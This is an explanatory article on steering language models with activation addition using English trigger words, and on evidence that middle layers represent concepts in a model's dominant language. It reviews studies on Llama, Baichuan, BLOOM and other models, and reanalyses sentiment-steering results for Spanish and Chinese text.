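# Steering a language model's output in other languages and modalities through its dominant-language representations

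## What does it mean to steer a model's output in one language with words from another?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one small piece at a time. Steering changes what the model writes by altering the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing the prompt or the model's learned parameters. Cross-lingual steering uses words in one language to alter the model's output in another. For example, a researcher might run a model on the English words "Good" and "Bad", subtract the internal vector for "Bad" from the one for "Good", and add the result inside the model while it continues a Spanish text. If the continuation becomes more favourable and stays in Spanish, the English words have steered the Spanish output.

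Researchers run such experiments to learn how one model processes different kinds of input. Most models are trained mainly on text in one language, usually English, yet they can also continue Chinese sentences, complete Python programs and do arithmetic, and some process images or sound. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that a model represents inputs with similar meanings near one another in a shared internal space, even when the inputs are of different kinds. Researchers can test this idea by steering a model with English words.

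### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state. In GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, a hidden state has 1,600 numbers.

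Each layer computes something from the hidden state and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any point, it is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. This makes steering possible, because a vector that a researcher adds by hand enters the sum in the same way as a layer's output and stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Later layers may well do so, since Elhage and colleagues report hints that some components clear parts of the sum by adding the negative of what is already there.

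After the last layer the model turns the hidden state into a prediction. Every token in the vocabulary has an output vector, its unembedding. The token's score is the dot product of that vector with the final hidden state: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the products. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(u(w) · h) / Σ exp(u(w′) · h)

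Here h is the final hidden state, u(w) is the unembedding of token w, and the sum in the denominator runs over every token w′ in the vocabulary. A token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable. The model selects a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The logit lens applies this last step early. It takes a hidden state from a middle layer, multiplies it by the unembeddings as though it came from the final layer, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. The method needs no training, and it works to the extent that the middle layers use the same coordinates as the output, which varies from model to model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens failed to produce plausible predictions for the openly available models BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that even where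 it seems to work, the same feature may take a different form from one layer to the next.

### Why most open models have a dominant language

A model's dominant language is the one that makes up most of its training text. For Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, that language is English. *All Languages Matter* (2023) reproduces a breakdown in which English makes up 89.70% of the training data and Chinese 0.13%. Another 8.38% has no identified language and is mostly program code, according to *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025). All other human languages, including Chinese, together make up the remaining share of about 2%.

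Few developers publish the language proportions of their training data, and *MEXA* (2024) treats Llama 2 as an exception. Meta disclosed that 8% of the training mix for the later Llama 3.1 was multilingual, but *What Carries Forward?* (2026) found that it gave no full breakdown by language.

Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated the missing figures by having each model generate 100,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens from an empty prompt. They identified the language of each sequence and used the resulting mix as an estimate of the training mix. For two sizes of Llama 2, the rank correlations between the estimated and published shares were 0.77 and 0.80, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of languages. These correlations support the ordering more than the exact percentages. Still, the estimated share of English in the training data of the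 widely used open models they compared was far higher than in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages in which about 40% of documents are English.

The make-up of the web explains only part of the imbalance, and Takase and Honda also point to incentives. Scores on tests such as translated school mathematics rose with the total computation spent on training, whatever the language, so a developer who wants high scores has little reason to add large amounts of Japanese or Thai. English dominance is common but not universal. The models that Wu and colleagues study include Baichuan-2, in which Chinese dominates, and BLOOM, whose training mixture is balanced enough that no language dominates.

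### Adding a vector

The method that the cross-lingual experiments borrow comes from Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, who named it activation addition, or ActAdd. Their version is English throughout, in the words that produce the vector as well as in the text being steered. They run the model on "Love" and record the hidden states at a chosen layer, do the same with "Hate", and subtract. They then multiply the difference by a number, add it to the hidden states of an unrelated prompt at the same layer, and let the remaining layers run as usual. With "Good" and "Bad" as the trigger words, the words from which the vector comes, the two steps are

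v = h("Good") − h("Bad")

h ← h + c·v

where h("Good") is the hidden state that the word "Good" produces at that layer, c is the strength, and the arrow means that the right-hand side takes the place of the old state. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, use the same formula, with γ for the strength, to steer text in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. In one of the original English demonstrations the prompt was "I hate you because". The unsteered model continued with an insult; with the love vector it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

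The experimenter has to choose a layer, a position in the text and a strength, all of which affect the result. Turner and colleagues expected middle layers to work best, based on earlier studies. When they tried a vector for the topic of weddings at different layers of GPT-2-XL, it already worked at the first layer, improved up to layer 6 and then declined. At the best layer, more than 90% of continuations mentioned weddings, against about 2% without steering. They added their vectors at the start of the prompt and usually kept the strength below 15. At a strength of 100, a wedding vector produced broken, repetitive sentences, which is known as output collapse. Wu and colleagues chose layer 17 and a strength of 5 for their Spanish and Chinese experiments, after seeing a larger effect at 5 than at 2. Reported successes therefore come from selected settings, and a failure may only mean that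 the settings were wrong.

The subtraction matters as much as the addition. Turner and colleagues report that adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" failed. At layer 10 and strength 3, the continuation of "I hate you because" stayed as hostile as before. One plausible reason is that the hidden state for "Love" reflects much besides affection, including that the input is a single capitalized English word. "Hate" shares these other properties, so subtracting its hidden state removes them.

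### An invented example in two dimensions

In this made-up example, a model's hidden states have two coordinates and its vocabulary has four tokens. The first coordinate measures how Spanish the text is, as opposed to English, and the second measures how positive it is. In a real model, these properties are spread across thousands of coordinates, and any single coordinate may not have a meaning that a person could name. The model is partway through a Spanish sentence that could end positively or negatively, and its hidden state is (2, 0), which means clearly Spanish and neutral in sentiment.

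The English trigger words produce the states Good (−1, 0.6) and Bad (−1, −0.4). Both have −1 on the language axis because both words are English, so subtracting Bad from Good gives v = (0, 1). Adding v with c = 1 moves the hidden state to (2, 1).

| Token | Unembedding | Score at (2, 0) | Probability | Score at (2, 1) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bueno | (1, 1) | 2 | 49% | 3 | 86% |
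| malo | (1, −1) | 2 | 49% | 1 | 12% |
| good | (−1, 1) | −2 | 0.9% | −1 | 1.6% |
| bad | (−1, −1) | −2 | 0.9% | −3 | 0.2% |

Steering a model with two English words made "bueno", Spanish for "good", much more likely. Tripling the steering strength raised its probability to 98%. The probability of "good" stayed under 2% at both strengths.

Adding the state for "Good" without the subtraction moves the hidden state to (1, 0.6) and raises the combined probability of the two English tokens from under 2% to 12%. Adding it three times moves the hidden state to (−1, 1.8), where "good" has a probability of 86% and the model has switched to English.

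The cancellation is exact here only because the made-up states have equal language coordinates. In real models it can be partial. Schut and colleagues found that vectors for the same concept in different languages closely resemble each other but keep a language-specific component. The example also sends the altered state straight to the output, whereas in a real model later layers process it first.

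### Other sources for the vector, and replacement

A second kind of intervention takes its vector from the output vocabulary, with no need to run the model on the trigger words:

v = u("good") − u("bad")

In the invented model this is (−1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (0, 2), which points the same way as the earlier vector and is twice as long, so half the strength has the same effect. Wu and colleagues use differences of unembeddings to steer code and sound. They avoid them for Spanish and Chinese because the output vectors of two languages may line up, as word vectors for different languages often do. In the invented model, for example, the Spanish difference, bueno minus malo, is also (0, 2). An English vector could then succeed simply because it is nearly the same as the Spanish one, and the experiment would show that the two vocabularies are aligned but reveal very little about the middle layers.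 A difference of hidden states, taken after the model has processed the words, is a better test of whether those layers represent the two languages alike.

Steering vectors taken from a model's vocabulary embeddings can also have quite different effects from those taken from its middle layers. Turner and colleagues compared the two in English on GPT-2-XL. Adding the difference between the layer-20 states for "Anger" and "Calm" made the model's continuations angry. Adding the difference between the two words' input embeddings at the same layer had at most a very small effect, which suggests that the first twenty layers do most of the processing that makes a word's vector usable for steering.

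The third kind of intervention discards the old hidden state and puts another in its place:

h ← h′

Researchers call this activation patching when h′ comes from another run of the same model. Replacing a state is more drastic than adding to it, because replacement discards everything the old state held at that layer and position. In the invented model, replacing (2, 0) with the state for "Good" gives "good" a probability of 68% and leaves the two Spanish tokens with 12% combined, so the language changes along with the sentiment. In a real model, attention can partly counter this by bringing back information about the language from other positions in the sentence. Replacement doesn't use the strength c, but researchers still have to choose the layer, the position and the source of the new state.

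### Why intervene rather than read

The logit lens can show that English words score highly in the middle of a model that is processing Chinese, but not that anything later in the model depends on them. Probes, small classifiers trained to detect a property in hidden states, have a similar weakness. The Bau Lab, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, warns in a course chapter that probe results may not reflect how the model does its own task. Wu and colleagues raise the possibility that a readable pattern in the hidden states is a "vestigial byproduct" of training, with no effect on the output.

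Two more invented models show the difference. Both have the state (2, 1) at a middle layer, where the logit lens gives "bueno" 86%. In the first model, the later layers pass the second coordinate on to the output. In the second, a later layer erases that coordinate and recomputes the sentiment from the earlier words of the sentence. Subtracting 2v at the middle layer changes the state to (2, −1) in both models. The first model then gives "malo" 86%, while the second model's output does not change. The intervention therefore distinguishes the two models, which the logit lens reading could not do.

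Almost any sufficiently large disturbance will change a model's output somehow, so steering supports a hypothesis only if it produces the change that the hypothesis predicts. Turner and colleagues claim causality only for the limited set of contexts they examined. A successful addition shows that the later layers respond to a direction when it is supplied, but not that the model produces and uses that direction by itself when it handles ordinary Spanish. Schut and colleagues add that steering can push hidden states outside their normal range, where the model's behaviour may reveal little about how it usually works. They therefore count a trial as a success only if the target word appears and the output has not collapsed into incoherence or stuttering.

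## Why would English words mean anything inside a model that is reading Chinese?

An English vector can have its intended effect on Chinese text only if the model's middle layers represent the two languages in much the same way. Training could instead have given each language its own region, and a vector made from English words would then be noise in the Chinese region. Researchers expected the vector to work because they had found that English words often scored highly in the middle layers while a model processed another language, and that a sentence and its translation produced similar hidden states there.

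### English words in the middle of Llama 2

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, tested Llama 2 on word puzzles that contained no English. One prompt lists four French words, each with its Chinese translation, and then a fifth French word, "fleur", for the model to translate. The final layer correctly ranked 花 first, but when the researchers applied the logit lens to earlier layers, they found "flower".

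To measure the effect, the researchers needed words that clearly belong to one language, so they could not use tokens such as "an", which is common in English, French and German. They searched the vocabulary for Chinese words that are single tokens and have a single-token English translation, and kept 139. They translated these into three more languages and dropped any word that begins with the same token as its English version, which left 115 Russian, 104 German and 56 French words. The models had to translate a word, repeat a word or fill a gap in a sentence. For each prompt, the researchers could then track the probability of the right answer and of its English equivalent from layer to layer.

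The largest Llama 2 has 80 layers. When it translated into Chinese, the logit lens spread probability almost evenly over the vocabulary in the first 40 layers, so neither the Chinese word nor the English one had any noticeable probability. (The entropy, which measures this spread, was about 14 bits, equivalent to about 16,000 equally likely tokens out of 32,000.) From layer 41 to layer 70, the entropy fell to one or two bits, equivalent to two to four tokens, and the English word led. The Chinese word took over in the last ten layers. The two smaller models showed the same pattern, and so did the gap-filling task.

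The English stage was weaker when the model only had to repeat a word, and for Chinese the English word had no clear lead over the correct Chinese one. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the model's vocabulary is the reason. All the Chinese words they used are single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words, and the English stage seems weaker for languages that have whole-word tokens.

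The logit lens detects only the part of a hidden state that lies along the unembeddings. Wendler and colleagues measured that part on a scale where an average token's own unembedding would score 100%, and in the middle layers it came to about 20%. It rose to 30% only in the last ten layers, as Chinese became dominant. The lens therefore misses most of a middle-layer state, and the part it misses may hold the context of the prompt or the language that the answer should be in. For this reason, they do not conclude that Llama 2 translates the puzzle into English, solves it and translates the answer back.

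They propose instead that the middle layers represent concepts, and that English words lie closest to those concepts because the model saw so much English in training. Suppose that, in the invented model with one coordinate for language and one for sentiment, long exposure to English has given "good" the unembedding (−1, 1.5), while "bueno" stays at (1, 1). A hidden state of (0, 2) favours neither language, but it scores 3 for "good" and 2 for "bueno", so the logit lens would show "good" as 2.7 times as probable. On this account, the model relies on English more for its concepts than for its words.

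Wendler and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles are simple, and ordinary text rarely has one obvious next word. Their results also come from a single family of models, apart from early evidence that Mistral-7B behaves the same way.

### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu and colleagues generalized these findings into the semantic hub hypothesis and tested it on natural text and other kinds of input. The name comes from a hub-and-spoke model of human memory that the neuroscientists Karalyn Patterson, Peter Nestor and Timothy Rogers described in 2007. In their model, separate brain regions for sight, hearing and the other senses (the spokes) feed one region that integrates what a person knows about something (the hub). They placed the hub in the anterior temporal lobe, near the front of the brain's side. The analogy helps readers picture the hypothesis and partly motivates it, since brains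 and language models both have limited capacity and could save some by sharing representations, but it isn't evidence about what a language model does.

For language models, the hypothesis is that early layers convert input of any data type into a common representation, middle layers compute with it, and late layers convert the result into the form the output requires. The main alternative is that a model divides its representation space into separate regions and processes each data type in its own region.

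A bare similarity between two hidden states is hard to interpret, because in a space with thousands of dimensions there is no obvious standard for "close". Wu and colleagues therefore test comparisons. Their translation test asks whether

sim(h(a), h(b)) > sim(h(a), h(r))

where a is a Chinese sentence, b is its English translation, r is an unrelated English sentence, and h is the hidden state at the end of each text. The similarity here is the cosine, the dot product of two vectors divided by their lengths, so that only their directions count.

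Their continuation test applies when a model has a dominant language. For an English-dominant model and an unfinished Chinese sentence a, it asks whether

sim(h(a), u(English continuation)) > sim(h(a), u(Chinese continuation))

where u is the unembedding of the next word in each language. If a means "This paper is so hard to", for instance, the test compares "write" with the Chinese word 写. The similarity is now the plain dot product, so the test amounts to asking which of the two words the logit lens ranks higher.

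A model can pass either test without passing the other. Translations might lie close together in a region that doesn't resemble any language's output vocabulary. Or English words might score highly in the middle layers even though Chinese and English sentences with the same meaning have quite different states.

### Translations lie close together

For the translation test, Wu and colleagues used 5,260 professionally translated English-Chinese sentence pairs. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: the English-dominant Llama 2 and Llama 3, the Chinese-dominant Baichuan-2, and the more balanced BLOOM. The English-dominant models tended to switch back to English after a complete Chinese sentence, which would have confused the comparison. The researchers therefore added "This represents", or the Chinese equivalent, after each sentence and recorded the model's state after those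 words. The added words make all the states more alike, whether or not the sentences match, so the researchers subtracted the average similarity of non-matching pairs.

In all four models translations were more similar than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

Two texts can also have similar states for shallow reasons, such as containing the same names or numerals. To check for this, Wu and colleagues paired English sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a logical notation that records who did what to whom. They then swapped the two names in the notation, which keeps the same words but makes the meaning wrong. Across 2,233 such sentences, the correct notation was still closer to the sentence than the altered one was, though in BLOOM the difference was hardly better than chance. Similarly, the states for "5+3" were closer to those for "two plus six" than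 to those for expressions with a different value. These controls make a purely word-by-word explanation unlikely for the stronger models, but they do not test Chinese directly.

### Which language the middle layers favour

The continuation test ran Llama 3 on 1,000 unfinished passages from Chinese Wikipedia. Llama 3's tokens often do not match whole Chinese words, so Wu and colleagues kept only positions where the next token was a complete Chinese word with a dictionary translation into English. In their example sentence, "Today is a happy day", only the word for "today" meets this condition. The sample therefore over-represents common words with simple translations, where an English equivalent is easiest to find.

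In the early layers, the logit lens gave neither word more than a chance probability. From about layer 17, the English word was much more probable than the Chinese word that actually came next, and it remained more probable until layer 31, near the end of the model.

In a further analysis that did not need matched words, Wu and colleagues used web text to estimate how strongly each token indicates each language. They used these estimates to convert every logit-lens reading for 10,000 English and Chinese Wikipedia sentences into a probability for each language. In the English-dominant models, English was the most probable language in the middle layers even when the text was Chinese, and Chinese became the most probable only in the final layers. Results were similar for versions with 70 billion parameters.

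The pattern was reversed in Baichuan-2, a Chinese-dominant model. When it processed English sentences, its middle layers were closer to Chinese and its last layers were closer to English. The middle layers seem to be closest to whichever language dominated the training text. This is evidence against any explanation based on a property of English itself, such as its grammar or spelling.

No language dominated BLOOM's middle layers, where the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. Yet BLOOM had passed the translation test. A model can evidently represent translations similarly without those representations resembling English or any other language. A dominant language seems to let people read the shared space in its words. The English readings are therefore a useful clue for steering but perhaps not a requirement, since a vector from one language could in principle work in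 another wherever translations have similar states.

The parallel results for code, images and sound come from smaller and more varied tests. Wu and colleagues looked at 6,923 commas inside lists in Python programs, where English would often continue with "and". In the middle layers of Llama 2, the hidden state was closer to "and" than to "or", "not" or the code that actually followed. Just before a function argument, it was also closer to the argument's name, such as "start" or "end", than to the value the programmer had written. In LLaVA and Chameleon, two models that take both pictures and text, the hidden states for 1,000 photographs were closer to their own captions than to other captions. When the researchers showed LLaVA a plain red, green, blue or black image, the nearest token to a patch of it was the right colour word more than 20% of the time in the best layers. The match between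 patches of ordinary photographs and the names of the objects in them was clear in LLaVA but not statistically significant in Chameleon. In SALMONN, a model for sound and text, the hidden states for recordings were closer to their own labels, such as "duck quacking", than to the labels of other recordings.

### How often generated words pass through English

Schut and colleagues studied sentences that the models wrote themselves, rather than Wikipedia passages. Each of four models generated 720 sentences. For every word, the researchers collected the English words that the logit lens showed at that position across the layers. GPT-4o then picked the closest match to the generated word and graded it from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (exact translation). The researchers counted a word as passing through English if its match scored 4 or 5, and they checked 100 of the grades by hand.

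| Model | Main training languages | Share of Mandarin words passing through English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 0.71 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 0.55 |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 0.41 |

The share falls as the number of main training languages rises, which fits the idea that a more varied training mix makes a model rely less on English. Schut and colleagues point out that this cannot be the whole explanation, because French and German are main training languages of both Mixtral and Llama, yet Mixtral has the higher share in both (0.63 against 0.57 for French, and 0.71 against 0.58 for German). Schut and colleagues also suggest that smaller models may rely more on English because they have less capacity, but Aya has the lowest share of all with half as many parameters as Llama. Within Llama, Dutch has the lowest share, 0.51, although it is not one of the model's main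 training languages. The four models differ in many ways at once, so the cause is unclear.

In Llama and Aya, nouns and verbs often pass through English, but prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely do. When Llama continued a French sentence about a boat gliding over a calm lake, English words for water, lake and sun appeared in the middle layers before the French ones, but no English equivalent appeared before "du" or "le". In a Dutch sentence about people who grow their own food, the English word "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote the Dutch verb "kweken". Schut and colleagues take this as a hint that the model prepares some words in English in advance.

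If only the words that carry the topic pass through English, English trigger words for a topic or sentiment are a natural choice for steering, and English grammatical words are much less promising. Part of the difference between the two kinds of words may come from the scoring, however, because a preposition often has no single English equivalent for GPT-4o to find. The scoring is also lenient in places. In one example from its instructions, "how" counts as a close synonym of the Dutch "waarop", literally "on which". The shares are therefore more useful for comparing models than as exact frequencies.

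Words spelled alike in two languages cause a separate problem. "Water" is both an English and a Dutch word. If the logit lens shows "water" while a model writes Dutch, the model could have passed through English or settled on the Dutch word early, and the token alone doesn't show which. Schut and colleagues mark the part of each share that such words could account for. In their word list, 14 Dutch words have the same spelling as their English counterparts, among them "bank", "film" and "hand". No Mandarin word does, so the Mandarin shares are the clearest evidence in the study. The same problem arises between other languages that share a script, including Chinese and Japanese, which have many characters in common.

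### Models with more Japanese

Baichuan-2 and Llama differ in more than their main language. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compares three more closely matched models, each with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. Only 0.10% of Llama 2's training text was Japanese. Swallow is Llama 2 after further training on 100 billion tokens, about a twentieth of the number in Llama 2's original training, and 90% of these additional tokens were Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

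The researchers gave the models the same three types of puzzle that Wendler and colleagues used, with 166 words or phrases in English, French, Japanese and Chinese. They chose words that Chinese and Japanese write with different characters, such as 原则 and 原則 for "principle". Because many of these words take several tokens, they multiplied the probabilities of each word's tokens, feeding each token back to the model before reading the probability of the next.

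When the answer was Japanese, English appeared in Llama 2's middle layers, while both languages appeared in those of Swallow, a version of Llama 2 trained further on Japanese. Further training can therefore change which languages appear in the middle layers, though in Swallow it added Japanese without removing English. In LLM-jp, English was almost absent when the puzzle was entirely in Japanese.

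The answers in French and Chinese are more revealing because neither language was prominent in any of the three training sets. LLM-jp's middle layers favoured Japanese when the model answered in Chinese, and English when it answered in French. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a model with two strong languages draws on the one closer to the output language. Swallow was an exception. When it translated between French and Chinese, Japanese was more probable in its middle layers if the output was French than if it was Chinese. The researchers could not explain this, but suggest that Swallow's training text may have included some French-Chinese word pairs.

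They also asked a few questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the month in which the Japanese school year begins. The middle layers favoured answers that fit the culture of their main language, and later layers moved towards the answer that fits the language of the question. The set of questions is too small to show how common this is, but the results suggest that the language of the middle layers can affect what a model is about to answer, as well as the words it uses.

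### Newer models

Developers have added more languages to their training text since Llama 2. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, repeated the word puzzles on Llama-2-7B, Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B, in order from least to most multilingual. They left English out of the translation pairs but still tracked its probability. English competed strongly with the right answer in Llama 2, less in Aya and least in Apertus, where the target language's probability also rose earlier. This agrees with the Mandarin shares above, although Bayazit and colleagues found that other ways of reading the same hidden states give English less weight.

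*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) compares Qwen-3 with two models adapted to Japanese, CAT-Thinking and a version of Swallow. On difficult science questions in English, the logit lens showed Qwen-3 shifting to English tokens at an earlier layer than the other two. Because Chinese and Japanese share many characters, the study could only separate English from non-English tokens, so its results don't show whether Chinese or Japanese came before the shift.

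Qian and Scherrer (2026) ran a more direct test in *Language Defaults Before Content*, using activation patching on Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. They looked for sentences that the model translates well in one direction and badly in another. They then copied the hidden state at the end of the good prompt into the run on the bad prompt, one layer at a time. In six of their sets, the good prompt asked for English and the bad one asked for a different language.

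Copying a state from before layer 15 changed almost nothing. Copying one from layer 15 or 16 switched the output to English and raised a score for overlap with the correct English translation from about 8 to 28.5, whether the state came from the same sentence or an unrelated one. A state from the same sentence worked better only from layer 17 onward, which indicates that the sentence's content had become available at that position by then.

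These prompts all asked for English, so the switch alone shows only that layer 16 can carry a request for English. The argument that English is a default depends on comparing it with other target languages. When the good prompt asked for another specific language, the output did not settle on that language until about layer 24. Qian and Scherrer report that logit-lens readings support the same order, and that they found it again in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, at different layers.

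## Can English trigger words change the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text?

English trigger words moved the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text in the intended direction in all eight conditions that Wu and colleagues tested. But most of the shifts were small, and only two were clearly larger than the variation between runs.

### How to run the experiment

Wu and colleagues adapted the English sentiment experiment of Turner and colleagues. They had the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 continue 1,000 Spanish texts from InterTASS, a collection of tweets, and 1,000 Chinese texts from a multilingual set of Amazon reviews.

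Wu and colleagues used "Good" and "Bad" as the English trigger words. For comparison, they also steered the Spanish texts with the equivalents "Bueno" and "Malo", and the Chinese texts with 好 and 坏. They computed each vector by activation addition at layer 17 of 32, subtracting the negative word's activations from the positive word's, and reversed the subtraction for negative steering. They added the vector at the same layer with a strength of 5, at the beginning of the sequence because sentiment belongs to a whole sentence and no single later position was an obvious target.

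The models sampled each token from the most probable candidates that together held 30% of the probability (a top-p of 0.3, at temperature 1). A frequency penalty of 1 lowered a token's score each time it appeared. The researchers took these settings from Turner and colleagues without tuning them, and ran every condition ten times, with different random seeds.

To keep the Llama models from switching to English, Wu and colleagues added an instruction in Spanish or Chinese that means "All of the following text is in Spanish" or "in Chinese". The conference version of their paper does not mention this instruction, but it has the same results as the preprints that do, so a replication should include the instruction. They do not state how long the prefixes and continuations were, or whether they applied the vector to the instruction or to the text after it. Anyone repeating the experiment would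 have to look for these details in their released code.

### What the three measures can miss

The researchers scored the continuations with trained models. For sentiment, they used *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student*, a small classifier for twelve languages, including Spanish and Chinese. Its developer trained it to reproduce another model's judgements, so it may have inherited that model's mistakes. Classifiers like this can miss irony or react to one positive word in a nonsensical sentence. A higher score means more positive text, but Wu and colleagues don't explain how they turned the classifier's output into a number. An average of 0.143 therefore doesn't mean that 14.3% of the texts were positive.

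They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a text is easier to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | prefix, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens in the continuation, and p is the probability that a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, assigns to each token given the preceding text. If it assigns one token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens each time. Repetitive text can still have low perplexity, because a phrase becomes easy to predict once it has appeared several times. Llama-3.1-70B is also closely related to the models under test, so it may predict their output unusually well. Wu and colleagues report similar trends with Mistral-Nemo, a model from another developer.

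A multilingual model turns the prefix and the continuation into vectors that represent their meaning, and the relevance score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. A continuation that just copied the prefix would score very well. All the averages lie between 0.839 and 0.870, and Wu and colleagues give no score for an unrelated continuation, so it is hard to tell whether a fall of 0.02 is serious.

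None of the three measures shows which language the continuation is in. The classifier and the relevance model both handle English, so a cheerful English sentence after a Spanish tweet could count as a success.

### The results

In the tables, the number after ± is the standard deviation across the ten seeds. These are Wu and colleagues' results for Llama-3:

| Text | Steering | Trigger words | Sentiment | Relevance | Perplexity |
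|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | none | none | 0.143 ± 0.022 | 0.861 ± 0.002 | 7.35 ± 1.19 |
| Spanish | negative | Spanish | 0.125 ± 0.034 | 0.842 ± 0.004 | 10.54 ± 2.39 |
| Spanish | negative | English | 0.139 ± 0.026 | 0.857 ± 0.002 | 8.75 ± 2.20 |
| Spanish | positive | Spanish | 0.175 ± 0.035 | 0.856 ± 0.002 | 7.98 ± 2.04 |
| Spanish | positive | English | 0.159 ± 0.026 | 0.859 ± 0.003 | 7.35 ± 1.01 |
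| Chinese | none | none | 0.178 ± 0.030 | 0.869 ± 0.004 | 11.06 ± 3.12 |
| Chinese | negative | Chinese | 0.152 ± 0.040 | 0.866 ± 0.005 | 10.78 ± 2.66 |
| Chinese | negative | English | 0.161 ± 0.029 | 0.864 ± 0.004 | 11.36 ± 1.13 |
| Chinese | positive | Chinese | 0.153 ± 0.034 | 0.870 ± 0.004 | 11.12 ± 3.12 |
| Chinese | positive | English | 0.179 ± 0.032 | 0.869 ± 0.003 | 10.90 ± 3.25 |

The results for Llama-2 vary more from one condition to another:

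| Text | Steering | Trigger words | Sentiment | Relevance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | none | none | 0.144 ± 0.014 | 0.850 ± 0.006 | 8.58 ± 0.57 |
| Spanish | negative | Spanish | 0.143 ± 0.012 | 0.847 ± 0.006 | 8.84 ± 0.79 |
| Spanish | negative | English | 0.097 ± 0.024 | 0.847 ± 0.005 | 8.99 ± 0.72 |
| Spanish | positive | Spanish | 0.164 ± 0.018 | 0.844 ± 0.005 | 9.11 ± 0.50 |
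| Spanish | positive | English | 0.149 ± 0.015 | 0.849 ± 0.006 | 8.35 ± 0.30 |
| Chinese | none | none | 0.223 ± 0.036 | 0.844 ± 0.009 | 14.63 ± 2.65 |
| Chinese | negative | Chinese | 0.117 ± 0.080 | 0.840 ± 0.011 | 15.29 ± 2.47 |
| Chinese | negative | English | 0.156 ± 0.076 | 0.842 ± 0.008 | 14.80 ± 2.24 |
| Chinese | positive | Chinese | 0.359 ± 0.077 | 0.839 ± 0.010 | 545.94 ± 1544.36 |
| Chinese | positive | English | 0.227 ± 0.038 | 0.845 ± 0.009 | 14.14 ± 2.42 |

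Wu and colleagues call steering with English words "consistently successful" and about as effective as steering with words from the text's own language. The results support the first claim, since negative steering with English words lowered the sentiment score and positive steering raised it for both models and both languages. Fluency and relevance changed little.

However, most of the shifts were small. In Llama-3, the English words moved the score by between 0.001 and 0.017, all less than the standard deviation of the unsteered runs. The two large shifts, 0.047 for Spanish and 0.067 for Chinese, both came from negative steering in Llama-2. Positive steering with English words raised the score by 0.016 for Spanish in Llama-3 and by 0.005 or less in the other three cases. In another version of their paper, *Activation Addition* (2023), Turner and colleagues reported state-of-the-art results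 at turning negative text positive, but only in English.

### How large the shifts are against the spread

A standard deviation describes how much single runs differ, but an average over ten runs varies less. One way to account for this is to divide the gap between positive and negative steering by its standard error, √((s₊² + s₋²)/10), where s₊ and s₋ are the two standard deviations. For English words and Spanish text in Llama-2, the gap is 0.149 − 0.097 = 0.052 and its standard error is 0.009, so the gap is 5.8 standard errors. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of less than about two standard errors.

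| Model and text | Gap with English words | In standard errors | Gap with own-language words | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, Spanish | 0.020 | 1.7 | 0.050 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3, Chinese | 0.018 | 1.3 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Llama-2, Spanish | 0.052 | 5.8 | 0.021 | 3.1 |
| Llama-2, Chinese | 0.071 | 2.6 | 0.242 | 6.9 |

By this measure, the English words had a clear effect in Llama-2 and an uncertain one in Llama-3. The calculation treats all runs as independent. If every condition used the same seeds, comparing the conditions seed by seed might detect smaller effects, but that would require the result of each run.

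The seeds also capture only the variation from choosing tokens at random. Wu and colleagues tried one pair of trigger words in each language, at one layer and one strength. Another pair, such as "Excellent" and "Terrible", might have worked better or worse, and the standard deviations don't account for that.

### The uneven cases

Spanish and Chinese trigger words were not a reliable benchmark for the English ones. In Llama-2, the negative Spanish vector barely changed Spanish sentiment (0.143, against 0.144 without steering), while the English one lowered it to 0.097. In Llama-3, both Chinese vectors lowered Chinese sentiment from 0.178, the negative one to 0.152 and the positive one to 0.153. Because opposite vectors had nearly the same effect, they were probably disturbing the model in some general way rather than steering its sentiment. One possible reason is that 好, the Chinese word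 for "good", also commonly means "very" or "OK".

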